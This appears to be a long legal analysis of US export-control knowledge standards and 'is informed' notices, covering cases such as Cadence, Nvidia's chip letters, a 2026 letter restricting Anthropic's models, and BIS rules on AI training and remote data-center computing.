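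The charges also concerned a present fact, the customer's identity, and an Entity List sale can violate the rules whatever the seller knew. BIS charged Cadence separately, without alleging knowledge, because gaps in Cadence's systems had let Huawei and two other listed companies download software. Under an end-use catch-all, BIS cannot bring a charge without alleging knowledge. If the government had to show that a seller foresaw what an unlisted buyer would do, Cadence would be a useful precedent for the kinds of evidence that count, but not for how far ahead a seller must anticipate a buyer's actions.

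### Whose knowledge counts

A company can "know" something that none of its compliance staff knows. BIS warns in its guidance that it can impute an employee's knowledge to the firm. Carlson points out that nobody alleged Cadence's one-person compliance team knew the facts about CSCC. The sales, technical, finance and legal staff each knew some of them, and he argues that the law lets the government combine what different employees knew to establish what a company knew, but not what it intended.

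He bases this on cases outside export control, which support it less firmly than he suggests. In *United States v. SAIC*, a 2010 false-claims case that he cites, the appeals court refused to let a jury find guilty knowledge by combining information that different employees held innocently. The Cadence case didn't depend on combining employees' knowledge, since several individuals had each seen enough to know.

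An earlier case raised the opposite problem of a single dishonest employee. The export manager at Amplifier Research falsified paperwork, invented license numbers and lied to colleagues, and BIS charged the company itself with acting with knowledge. Export Law Blog objected that neither the definition of knowledge nor the violation provision addresses when a company, as distinct from an employee, knows something. It saw no sign that senior managers had ignored red flags, although the company had never audited the export manager's work. If the same approach applied to a research laboratory, one engineer's private opinion about where a project is heading might be treated as the laboratory's knowledge.

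### The European thresholds

The European Union sets three standards of knowledge in Article 4 of Regulation 2021/821. An exporter needs an authorization if the national authority has *informed* it that unlisted items are or may be intended for a prohibited use. An exporter that is *aware* that the items are intended for such a use must notify the authority. Member states may also require an authorization when the exporter has *grounds for suspecting* that the items are or may be intended for such a use.

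Suppose a German factory makes pumps with enough American parts to be subject to the EAR, and a buyer in Asia may be running a chemical weapons plant. The factory would face both American and European rules. The table shows what each standard would require of the factory, leaving out official notices.

| What the seller has learned | EU: "aware" | EU: "grounds for suspecting", where a state has adopted it | US: "knowledge" |
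|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer's engineer writes that the pumps will move nerve-agent ingredients | Notify the authority and await its decision | Apply for an authorization | Apply for a BIS license |
| Nobody admits anything, but the seller thinks a weapons plant is much the likeliest explanation | Arguable, since the regulation does not define "aware" | Apply for an authorization | Apply for a BIS license |
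| The buyer declines installation and gives no reason | Nothing yet | Perhaps apply, if this is enough for suspicion | Inquire, then ship only if the answer explains the refusal |

The American standard falls between the two European ones. A suspicion threshold covers more sales because the seller need only suspect, rather than know, that the goods *may* be intended for a weapon. The "aware" threshold requires more certainty but leaves officials to judge the risk. All the European standards refer to what someone intends, while the American item rules refer to what will happen. For research, an intention may be easier to establish than an outcome, because a laboratory can state a goal long before anyone can tell whether it will succeed.

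### How high is a "high probability"?

The EAR attach no number to "high probability," and neither does the eCFR's *§ 231.106 Knowingly*, which uses the same wording in another set of Commerce Department rules. A high probability must be less than substantial certainty, because the EAR definition mentions "substantially certain" facts separately and those words would otherwise be redundant. BIS's 2004 position implies a lower limit just above 50 percent, but the commenters who called "more likely than not" a substantive change evidently thought the existing threshold was higher. An exporter that estimates a 60 percent chance of weapons use therefore cannot tell from the text whether it needs a license.

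The answer matters most when a prediction has several steps. Suppose the manufacturer sees an 80 percent chance that a trading company will resell its pumps to a certain workshop, and a 70 percent chance that the workshop, if it gets them, will put them in a missile. The chance of both is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 percent, which would count as knowledge on BIS's 2004 reading but perhaps not on the commenters'. Adding a third step at 70 percent lowers the chance to 39 percent, which is too low to count on either reading. Forecasts about how research will be used tend to have many such steps.

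In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court held that willful blindness requires a person to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate actions to avoid learning it. The Court did not say what percentage counts as a high probability. The EAR definition of knowledge is broader, because willful avoidance is only one way to prove awareness.

Carlson and Huneke say that high probability has no bright line, and illustrate this with a bribery conviction that a federal appeals court upheld in 2011. The defendant knew that corruption was pervasive in a former Soviet state, that privatizations there were especially prone to it, and that the press had accused his business partner of corruption. He had also put shell companies between himself and the partner. The first two facts were general knowledge about the country. If courts read the EAR the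 same way, background knowledge about an industry could help prove what an exporter knew about a particular sale, though the case does not suggest it would be enough alone.

How much weight a single warning carries is also unsettled. In a case against a company called Unisol, BIS concluded that Unisol knew its sale of certain cameras was illegal, based on a notice from another company. GW Thompson Law, a law firm's site, questions whether an outside tip is enough, particularly since the charging letter did not address whether anyone at Unisol had read the tip. Carlson and Huneke advise companies that see red flags to ship only after establishing that evasion will not happen. That is prudent for a company that wants to avoid an investigation, but BIS's own guidance requires only a satisfactory explanation.

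BIS can reduce the uncertainty by publishing what it knows. In May 2025 it issued guidance on advanced Chinese chips, including certain Huawei Ascend models, that it believed had probably been designed or made in violation of the EAR. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes this as giving industry BIS's own knowledge. A company that has read the guidance and deals in those chips anyway will struggle to argue that it thought a violation unlikely.

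## What changes when the government informs the exporter?

Guidance like BIS's notice on Huawei chips still leaves the exporter to decide whether it knows enough to need a license. BIS can also make that decision itself by telling a company that a certain transaction needs a license. From then on the company needs one, whatever it knew or believed before. Export lawyers call this an "is informed" notice.

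### Notice in place of knowledge

Under a 2001 text of the nuclear catch-all, BXA (now BIS) could inform an exporter that it needed a license to send specified items to specified end users because of "an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to" a prohibited nuclear activity. Section 744.22, on military intelligence, gives BIS the same power, which it can use by writing to one company, amending the EAR or publishing a separate notice in the Federal Register. The threshold is lower for US persons. Section 744.6 in the eCFR lets BIS require a license for an activity that "could involve" support for a listed end use.

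Suppose BIS has intelligence reports linking the fertilizer company that ordered twelve pumps to a rocket project. The manufacturer has never seen the reports, but BIS writes to say that any pump for this buyer needs a license. If the manufacturer ships anyway, the government has to show only that it gave notice and that the pumps went to that buyer without a license. It doesn't have to show what the manufacturer believed or even that there was a rocket, and the shipment is a violation even if the buyer uses every pump to make fertilizer.

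The notice also removes the argument over what counts as a high probability, because BIS judges the risk. The EAR set no numerical threshold for unacceptable risk. If the case becomes criminal, the letter helps prove willfulness, since its recipient can hardly claim it didn't know about the license requirement. Not receiving a letter doesn't protect a company, because the ordinary catch-all still applies to anything it knows.

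A notice replaces only the knowledge element. The government must still prove the other elements, including that an item moved or, under section 744.6, that an activity could count as support.

### Letters that stop short of a license requirement

BIS also sends letters that warn a company without requiring it to apply for a license. BIS (2024) described these letters in July guidance meant mainly to stop goods from reaching Russia through other countries.

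| What BIS sends | What the recipient learns | What the recipient should do |
|---|---|---|
| "Supplier list" letter | Certain foreign companies have dealt with destinations or users of concern, though perhaps never with the recipient | Check any dealings with them for red flags, and resolve those it finds |
| Project Guardian request | BIS is looking for orders from a certain party or inquiries about a certain item | Refuse or suspend such orders and contact BIS |
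| "Red flag" letter | One of its own customers may have illegally passed on the same type of item | Resolve the red flag before filling the order |
| "Is informed" letter | A stated transaction or activity needs a license | Apply for the license or give up the transaction |

These letters affect the recipient's knowledge to different degrees. BIS says a supplier list shows a company where to look for red flags. WilmerHale's *BIS Sets Higher KYC Standards for Companies and Universities* (2024) treats the list as a red flag in itself, because the list obliges the recipient to inquire into companies it might otherwise have ignored. BIS equates a red flag letter or a Project Guardian request with "knowledge of high probability that a violation may occur", which is close to the EAR definition of knowledge. The recipient can overcome that presumption only with affirmative information that the customer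 has stopped diverting goods, and it should record how it checked. If it ships without resolving the flag, BIS will treat the warning as an aggravating factor in any penalty.

A manufacturer that receives an "is informed" letter needs a license even if it can prove that its customer is honest.

### Chips and chip-design software

Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The department doesn't publish them, so the public usually learns of one when a company has to warn its investors.

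On August 26, 2022, the government informed Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, that it needed a license to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia, according to a securities filing by the company. The requirement took effect immediately and put about $400 million of expected quarterly sales at risk. It also covered any future Nvidia chip that matched the A100 on two measures of performance. AMD, a competitor, received a similar notice. Six weeks later BIS published rules that restricted such chips for every exporter.

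Nvidia then designed weaker chips for the Chinese market. By April 2025 the main one was the H20, which fell below the published thresholds. On April 9 the government informed Nvidia that the H20 needed a license too, citing the risk that it would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in its next quarterly accounts, largely for inventory it could no longer sell. That August officials began licensing H20 sales and said they expected 15 percent of the revenue in return.

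In late May 2025, BIS sent letters to the main suppliers of chip-design software, including Synopsys, Siemens and Cadence, requiring licenses for sales to China. Synopsys suspended its financial forecasts. BIS withdrew the restrictions at the beginning of July, as the United States and China carried out a trade agreement. An "is informed" notice must be based on the risk of a prohibited end use, and it is hard to see how that risk could have changed in about six weeks. More likely, officials had found the letters useful in a negotiation.

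### A notice to every American

BIS can also inform everyone at once. In October 2022 it used section 744.6 to notify all US persons that they needed a license to support production at plants in China making advanced chips, such as logic chips at or below 16 nanometers. This applied even if they handled no item subject to the EAR. Within days ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-production machines, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

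Section 744.6 does not list advanced chips among its end uses. BIS got around this by finding that support for making them "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction, since weapons designers use supercomputers that contain such chips. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) calls this a "novel judgment". CSET described the rule as treating help for an advanced chip plant the same in law as help for a nuclear weapons program, but left open whether the two should be treated alike.

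In this precedent, BIS only had to argue that a civilian industry might contribute to an end use already on the list, rather than add a new one. Officials could make a similar argument to restrict AI research under existing law, because a very capable model might also help someone design a weapon, though each such argument would stretch the list's wording further.

A notice to the whole public also leaves some of the uncertainty that an individual letter removes. An engineer who receives a letter naming a factory knows what to avoid. Under the published notice, the engineer had to work out whether a given factory made chips beyond the thresholds. The main provisions applied to items that a US person *knew* would be used in such a factory, so BIS still had to prove that a particular person knew the facts that made the rule apply.

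### The letter to Anthropic

In June 2026, Commerce used an "is informed" letter against an AI model for the first time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had released Fable 5 on June 9 with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for hacking. It reserved Mythos 5, a version with stronger hacking abilities, for selected customers. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a license to provide either model to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the order, which applied "until further notice".

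The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so it shut off both models for everybody. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that officials had given no specific details of their concern. The company understood that someone had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and said the method exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The government's side regarded the flaw as grave. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said it could make a cyberweapon operable.

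Lutnick relied on section 744.22(b), the military-intelligence notice power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this odd, because the section concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, while the letter covered every foreign person. But the section also mentions diversion, so officials could argue that a model sold to a French bank might reach Chinese intelligence. They would still have to explain why that risk was unacceptable for every customer in every country.

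A harder problem for the government was whether Anthropic had exported anything. Users of Fable send it questions over the internet and receive answers, but they never obtain the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. Harvard Law Review notes that BIS has classified cloud computing as a service outside the EAR, and doubts that answering a prompt "releases" the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal framework at least plausible, partly because some answers might themselves be controlled technical information. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reported that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict ordinary chatbot access.

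Anthropic complied before any court settled the question. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". A company with 90 minutes to decide under that threat will follow the broadest reading of the letter, so the government's power was wider in practice than the text may allow.

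The restriction lasted 18 days. A second letter, on June 26, allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved entities. It also recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30.

### Is it a good way to regulate?

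Speed is the main argument for these notices. BIS can impose a license requirement the same day, without the public comment period regulators normally have to hold. The Anthropic letter shows how much faster this is than legislation. The House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access in January 2026, and five months later it was still not law.

The recipient also gains certainty, at least when the letter is well drafted. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) recounts that in May 2026 BIS reminded exporters that they needed licenses to ship advanced chips to companies headquartered in China. Many had apparently thought otherwise since BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule a year earlier. One supply-chain source estimated that exporters shipped hundreds of thousands of chips as a result (Quartz, 2026). Nvidia said the reminder changed nothing for it, because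 Commerce had already sent it a letter.

That episode also illustrates the objection that letters treat competitors unequally. If Nvidia was bound by its letter while other sellers read the public rule more generously, Nvidia lost sales to them because it knew the government's position. In Anthropic's case, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had tested all the models against the same standard.

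Defenders can reply that the inequality is often temporary, since letters tend to precede public rules. The chip rules did follow the August 2022 letters within six weeks, but the government withdrew the design-software letters and the Anthropic letter without extending them to anyone else.

A better defense of secrecy is that the evidence may come from spies or intercepted messages, and publishing it would warn the buyer. But secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell a security decision from a grudge or a bargaining tactic. Relations between Anthropic and the administration had already broken down over military uses of its models. In *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official told Axios that the letter followed a failed attempt to get the company to pause the release. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision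 rested on the government's own assessment of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the President's voluntary process for testing new models, a threat that makes the process much less voluntary.

Few outsiders can check such a decision. Kessler testified that "is informed" letters don't need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licensing involves. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from the statute people ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies in court. A company can still argue that BIS exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, and at least one litigant, Legion Legaltech, sued over the Anthropic letter on June 23. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which may leave a court little to decide.

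A small laboratory with an obscure project could not count on the political pressure that arguably corrected the Anthropic decision faster than a court would have. In that case, more than 80 cybersecurity specialists signed an open letter, and members of Congress demanded explanations. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that officials resort to blunt tools because they lack a standard process for evaluating models and proportionate remedies. His criticism seems right, and it applies beyond the Anthropic case because nothing in the notice power requires BIS to try a milder measure first.

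### A notice about one line of research

All of these letters concerned something officials could already name, such as a chip or a released model, but research toward superintelligence would be harder to name. Suppose Congress had banned such research and let BIS issue notices about work inside the United States. Officials learn that a developer is improving the method described earlier, which lets a coding program work for many hours without losing track of what it has done, and they want to stop that work.

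BIS says that every "is informed" letter specifies the items or activities it covers, the policy for reviewing license applications and how to apply. The last two are easy to specify, but the activity is harder to describe. Officials might identify it by the project's internal name, "Harbor". The developer could then close Harbor and move its engineers to the team that maintains software for banks, where they would build the same method. Every document would truthfully give the purpose as maintaining bank software, but once the program worked, the developer's own researchers could use it to write code for training the next model.

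Officials could instead set a technical limit and require a license for any program that works unaided for more than 24 hours. A developer could then avoid the license by splitting a 40-hour task into two 20-hour tasks, with the first program leaving notes for the second. Nvidia responded similarly to the October 2022 chip rules, selling China slightly slower chips that, in a BIS assessment Allen and Goldston quote, still offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. BIS tightened the thresholds a year later.

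A broader letter might cover any technique by which a program keeps records of its work to continue a task. That would stop the workaround, but also the banks' software and many ordinary coding assistants. If the developer couldn't separate the permitted uses from the forbidden one, it would face the choice Anthropic faced in June 2026 and might have to shut down everything. If the letter covered only record-keeping techniques that "could contribute to superintelligence", the developer would have to judge which ones could, and the notice was supposed to remove that uncertainty.

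Officials could send a second letter to cover a workaround, but only after they discovered it. A new chip has published specifications and customers abroad can test it, whereas a training method may exist for months only in a company's private code. According to Rozenshtein, the government learned of the flaw in Fable from an outside partner, reportedly Amazon, which could examine the model. Unless developers had to report their research or admit inspectors, BIS would probably learn of a method only after it had worked.

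A competitor that received no letter could hire Harbor's engineers and continue the work. If BIS wrote to every developer, it would tell them all which method the government considered most promising.

The letter would still make evasion riskier. Before it arrived, the engineers could say they had never thought of their work as a step toward superintelligence, but afterward they would know that the government saw it as one. If the ban also had an ordinary knowledge test, prosecutors could use the letter and any emails about why the team had moved as evidence that the developer knew what its banking project was for.

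## How have end-use controls been applied to AI training?

Emily Weinstein and Kevin Wolf argued in a 2023 CSET commentary that the weapons catch-alls cover some uses of AI without any new rule or notice. An AI model consists of software and technical information, so sending a US-origin model to a known missile project requires a license, just as selling it a pump does. The controls on US-person support also apply, even if anyone can download the model for free. Weinstein and Wolf add that the State Department's arms regulations bar Americans from helping a foreign person develop a listed weapon without authorization, whatever software they use.

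US export law does not cover people who develop AI without knowing, or being told by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), that their work could support a weapon of mass destruction. It also does not cover foreigners abroad who use foreign-made items outside US jurisdiction, or work inside the United States that involves no foreign person.

The knowledge requirement alone excludes most AI training from weapons end-use controls, because a company that trains a general language model usually knows of nobody who will use it to design a weapon. BIS has since brought more AI training under end-use controls, mostly by changing which fact the exporter must know.

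### Supercomputers and headquarters

In October 2022, BIS created a supercomputer end-use control in section 744.23 of the EAR. An exporter needs a license for certain chips and equipment if it knows they will go into a supercomputer in a restricted country. The EAR define a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion operations per second at 64-bit precision, or 200 quadrillion at 32-bit precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. The officials who wrote the rule were worried about weapons, but an exporter who knows about the supercomputer needs a license whether the owner will use it to simulate warheads, forecast the weather or train a chatbot.

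BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rule revised these controls a year later. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), the changes extended the supercomputer control from China to a longer list of countries. BIS also added paragraph (a)(3), which requires a license for advanced chips meant for an entity that is headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, or whose ultimate parent is. That group consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the control by having a subsidiary in Singapore buy the chips.

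Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) calls this paragraph of the regulations an end-user control, while Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) calls it an end-use control. The first label seems more accurate, because the requirement depends on where the customer is headquartered and not on what the chips will compute.

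### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS published a much broader rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have required a license to send any country advanced chips or the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning those whose developers have not published the weights. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes exceptions for close allies, approved data centers and small orders, which would have kept ordinary trade moving.

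The rule would have regulated training itself through the conditions BIS set for approved data centers. An approved center could fine-tune a controlled model (train a finished model further for a particular job) only if this took no more than 25 percent of the operations in the original training. The conditions did not prohibit letting customers run finished models, and would do so only if the United States placed equivalent limits on domestic computing.

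BIS never enforced the rule. It announced in May 2025 that it would not, and in November 2026 it formally rescinded most of the rule, including the control on model weights. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept both an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign chips made with US technology.

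### The policy statement of May 2025

BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 13, 2025) explains how the older catch-alls might apply to AI training. It lists three activities that may need a license. The first is supplying advanced chips to a party such as a cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train AI models for companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The second is transferring chips that a provider already has, with the same knowledge. The third is support by a US person who knows that the work will be used for such training or "may assist" it.

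BIS defines training as feeding large quantities of data into a model while using optimization algorithms to evaluate the quality of its outputs and improve its performance. The definition sets no minimum size beyond "large quantities" of data and does not distinguish between kinds of model, so it covers training a grocery chain's sales-forecasting model as well as a frontier language model. It excludes running a finished model and devising a new training method, at least until someone tries the method on data.

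The statement is unclear about what the exporter must know. BIS says the three activities may trigger a license requirement when there is knowledge that the model "will be used for a WMD or military-intelligence end use/user", but its descriptions of the activities mention only knowledge that someone will train a model for a company from a listed country.

Suppose an American company sells chips to a cloud provider in Japan, knowing that the provider will use them to train a translation model for a publisher in Shanghai. The seller has no reason to suspect a military connection. The seller needs no license under the statement if the introductory condition applies to all three activities, but if the descriptions stand alone, the sale meets all of their factual requirements.

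The first reading fits the text better and also fits the law, since a policy statement cannot add an end use to part 744. But BIS gave companies good reasons to act on the second reading. It had determined that access to advanced chips for training AI models "has the potential to enable" weapons and military-intelligence uses in these countries. It also warned that foreign parties that train models which *could* support such uses might go on the Entity List "even where no violation of the EAR occurs". Nearly any capable general model could support military intelligence in some way, so a cloud provider that wants to stay off the list has to look at who its customer is. A careful company would often turn the customer away without investigating the weapons use that the statement still names.

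### The data-center rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent time on the same chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centers there began to serve Chinese customers. BIS responded with the data-center rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. In WilmerHale's view, this unusual credit reflects a split within the government over whether to issue the rule.

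The rule's main provision is the new section 744.24. Under it, a person needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology if they know the items are going to a certain kind of data center. The requirement covers data centers that provide, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 units of "aggregate total processing performance", a measure of computing capacity, to or for companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country.

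This test does not require any link to weapons, espionage or even AI training. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers to them only when explaining why it adopted the rule. It says that this much computing can train or run advanced models, and that such models could support weapons programs, cyber-espionage, "algorithmic theft" and disinformation. A Chinese oil company that rents 1,000 high-end chips in Japan to model underground reservoirs meets the test just as a Chinese AI laboratory does.

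Training matters when the Chinese company is not the direct customer. Holland & Knight quote BIS as explaining that "for" a company covers customers from other countries that train models for a D:5 company, take part in training them, or provide models to it. This could cover a start-up in Bangalore that rents chips to train its own model and then licenses the model to a bank in Shanghai.

The control also applies after the chips are sold. If a Japanese data center buys chips to serve French customers and signs a large Chinese customer two years later, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a license even if someone else imported the chips. Sellers who ship without a license must tell the buyer about this requirement, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The article adds that BIS can use an "is informed"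 notice to require a license for specified items it considers too risky.

BIS will review license applications case by case. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) contrasts this with direct sales to companies from the same countries, which mostly face a presumption of denial. A Chinese company is therefore more likely to be allowed to rent the chips than to buy them. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary.

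Section 744.24 does not cover data centers in the United States. National Law Review explains that installing chips in Virginia is neither an export nor an in-country transfer. The same Chinese company could rent the same number of chips there without triggering the section.

### How much computing is 12 million?

Total processing performance, or TPP, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. A data center therefore crosses the 12,000,000 TPP threshold with 758 H100s, or 95 servers of eight. With Nvidia's newer chips, it needs only 334 B200s or 223 B300s, according to National Law Review's calculations.

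A useful comparison is how long such a cluster would take to perform 10^25 operations, the amount of training at which a separate Treasury rule bars American investment in a Chinese AI developer. At 16 bits per operation, 12,000,000 TPP equals 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17. Real training runs fall well short of peak speed because chips wait for data and for each other. At 40 percent utilization the calculation is:

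10^25 ÷ (7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4) ≈ 3.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 386 days.

Utilization of 40 percent is reasonable for large runs. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on H100s in 2024. The choice of precision matters more. TPP stays the same when a chip doubles its speed by halving the number of bits, so a company that trained entirely with 8-bit operations at the same utilization would need only about 193 days. The Llama model, however, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which would occupy the cluster for roughly four years at 16-bit precision.

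This threshold is low. Ninety-five H100 servers draw about one megawatt, while BIS's May 2025 guidance to exporters focused on data centers above 10 megawatts. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license. A cluster just under the new limit is too small to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, but large enough to test many new training methods on small models.

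TPP measures capacity, and the test in section 744.24 has no stated minimum period. A provider that rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company for one day would therefore be over the threshold, with the company performing about 2.7 × 10^22 operations at 40 percent utilization. If the company instead rented 700 for three years, it would perform nearly a thousand times as many operations, but the provider would be under the threshold.

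BIS anticipated that operators might split a customer's chips between buildings, so the threshold also covers "linked data centers", whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole", even if the connection is only digital. Two linked sites with 400 H100s each count as 800. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider keeping the computing for Chinese customers separate from the rest. But a company could rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected providers, for 2,100 in all, without any provider exceeding the limit. It would struggle to train one large model across them, but it could easily run a separate set of experiments at each.

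It is also unclear whose computing counts toward the total. Katten describes the threshold as computing provided to *a* restricted company, whereas WilmerHale writes that BIS counts the access that covered *companies* receive. If ten unrelated Chinese firms each rent 100 H100s in one building, nobody needs a license under Katten's wording, but the operator is well over the limit under WilmerHale's. A cautious operator would therefore count the ten firms' computing together.

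### What the seller must find out

Under the ordinary knowledge standard, a seller can usually rely on what its customer says unless something looks wrong. Note 3 to section 744.24 requires more of a company selling chips to a data center. The seller "will be expected to obtain" information about the data center's checks on its own customers, including whether people or companies from Macau or a D:5 country own or control any of them, directly or indirectly, and must be able to give this information to BIS.

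If the data center refuses or can't provide enough information, this is a red flag that "presumptively provides" the seller with knowledge. The seller can overcome the presumption only by resolving the red flag before shipping.

Suppose the Japanese operator declines to name its customers because its contracts require confidentiality. The American seller has dealt with the operator for years and honestly believes that it serves only Japanese banks. Under the general definition in the EAR, the seller could argue that it was not aware of a high probability of Chinese use. Under Note 3, that belief isn't enough without evidence. The seller might resolve the flag by getting an independent auditor's report on who owns the customers, but if it ships without resolving it, BIS will presume that it knew.

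This is the strictest knowledge rule in the cases discussed so far, and it works because a data center operator can find the missing fact fairly easily, by checking contracts and invoices and asking customers who their owners are. If the presumption concerned what a customer would eventually do with a trained model, even an honest operator might be unable to provide the information.

Note 2 also removes the usual allowance for small amounts of American content in foreign goods if the reexporter knows that the covered chips in those goods will be put to the restricted use.

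### The exemption for shopping and social media

Section 744.24 does not apply to computing used exclusively for a "commercial recommender system". BIS defines this as an AI tool "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to sort or recommend things that businesses offer, such as goods or online content, by looking at what users have done or bought before or at the features of the items themselves. A system that generates new text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify.

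The supplier must also report the arrangement to BIS, including the customer's name, the amount of computing and the checks the supplier has made. BIS's stated rationale is that online retailers and social media companies use these systems, and that their functions "do not pose the same national security threat."

This exemption is the only part of section 744.24 that depends on what the customer does with the computing power. A Chinese shopping site may rent 5,000 H100s in Japan if it uses them only to choose which shoes to show each shopper. If it uses them for an assistant that writes answers to shoppers' questions, the operator needs a license, although the assistant is just as commercial and probably just as harmless.

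BIS seems to have singled out models that generate text or software because they can do many other things, while a ranking system is hard to redirect to weapons design. That distinction is reasonable, but the chips are easy to redirect, and a data center operator may not be able to see what its customer is running on them. The word "exclusively" makes the legal condition strict but doesn't make violations easier to detect.

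Mixed uses are harder to classify. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) interprets the definition as excluding any system that incorporates a generative model. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the exclusion applies to systems designed or used to generate new content. A retailer that uses a language model internally to interpret product reviews but shows customers only a ranked list loses the exemption under Legal 500's reading but may keep it under WilmerHale's.

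BIS's regulation also conflicts with the preamble that explains it. Katten points out that the preamble allows operators that serve recommender systems to continue for 90 days, after which they need a license, whereas the regulation exempts them. The regulation's text would normally prevail, but Katten advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it. Even if it is available, the exemption is part of section 744.24 and does not seem to remove the license requirement in section 744.23(a)(3), which BIS now applies to a Chinese company that remotely uses more than half of a data center's computing power.

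### Does BIS have authority over rented computing?

In 2009 BIS advised that providing computing capacity over a network is a service and not subject to the EAR, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. It reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Cloud companies relied on the advice for years.

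The law firm WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the statutory authority for every part of the new rule. The firm notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to computing that customers use remotely. That suggests BIS thought it needed a new law. Congress has not passed the bill.

The doubt is weaker for new shipments of chips. If an American company exports servers to a data center and knows which customers will use them, the transaction has an item, a movement and a stated end use, as under any other catch-all control. BIS can argue that it is regulating the servers and that the rented service is only the use that makes them sensitive. The change-of-use provision is harder to justify, though the EAR already treated a change in an item's end use as a transfer.

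The transition provision for existing arrangements is harder to defend. A data center that was providing more than the threshold to covered companies before publication has 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions." If its chips are already installed and its customers stay the same, the chips have not moved and their use has not changed. WilmerHale observes that BIS does not specify which prohibition such a license would lift. The threat of losing future chips may persuade operators to apply anyway.

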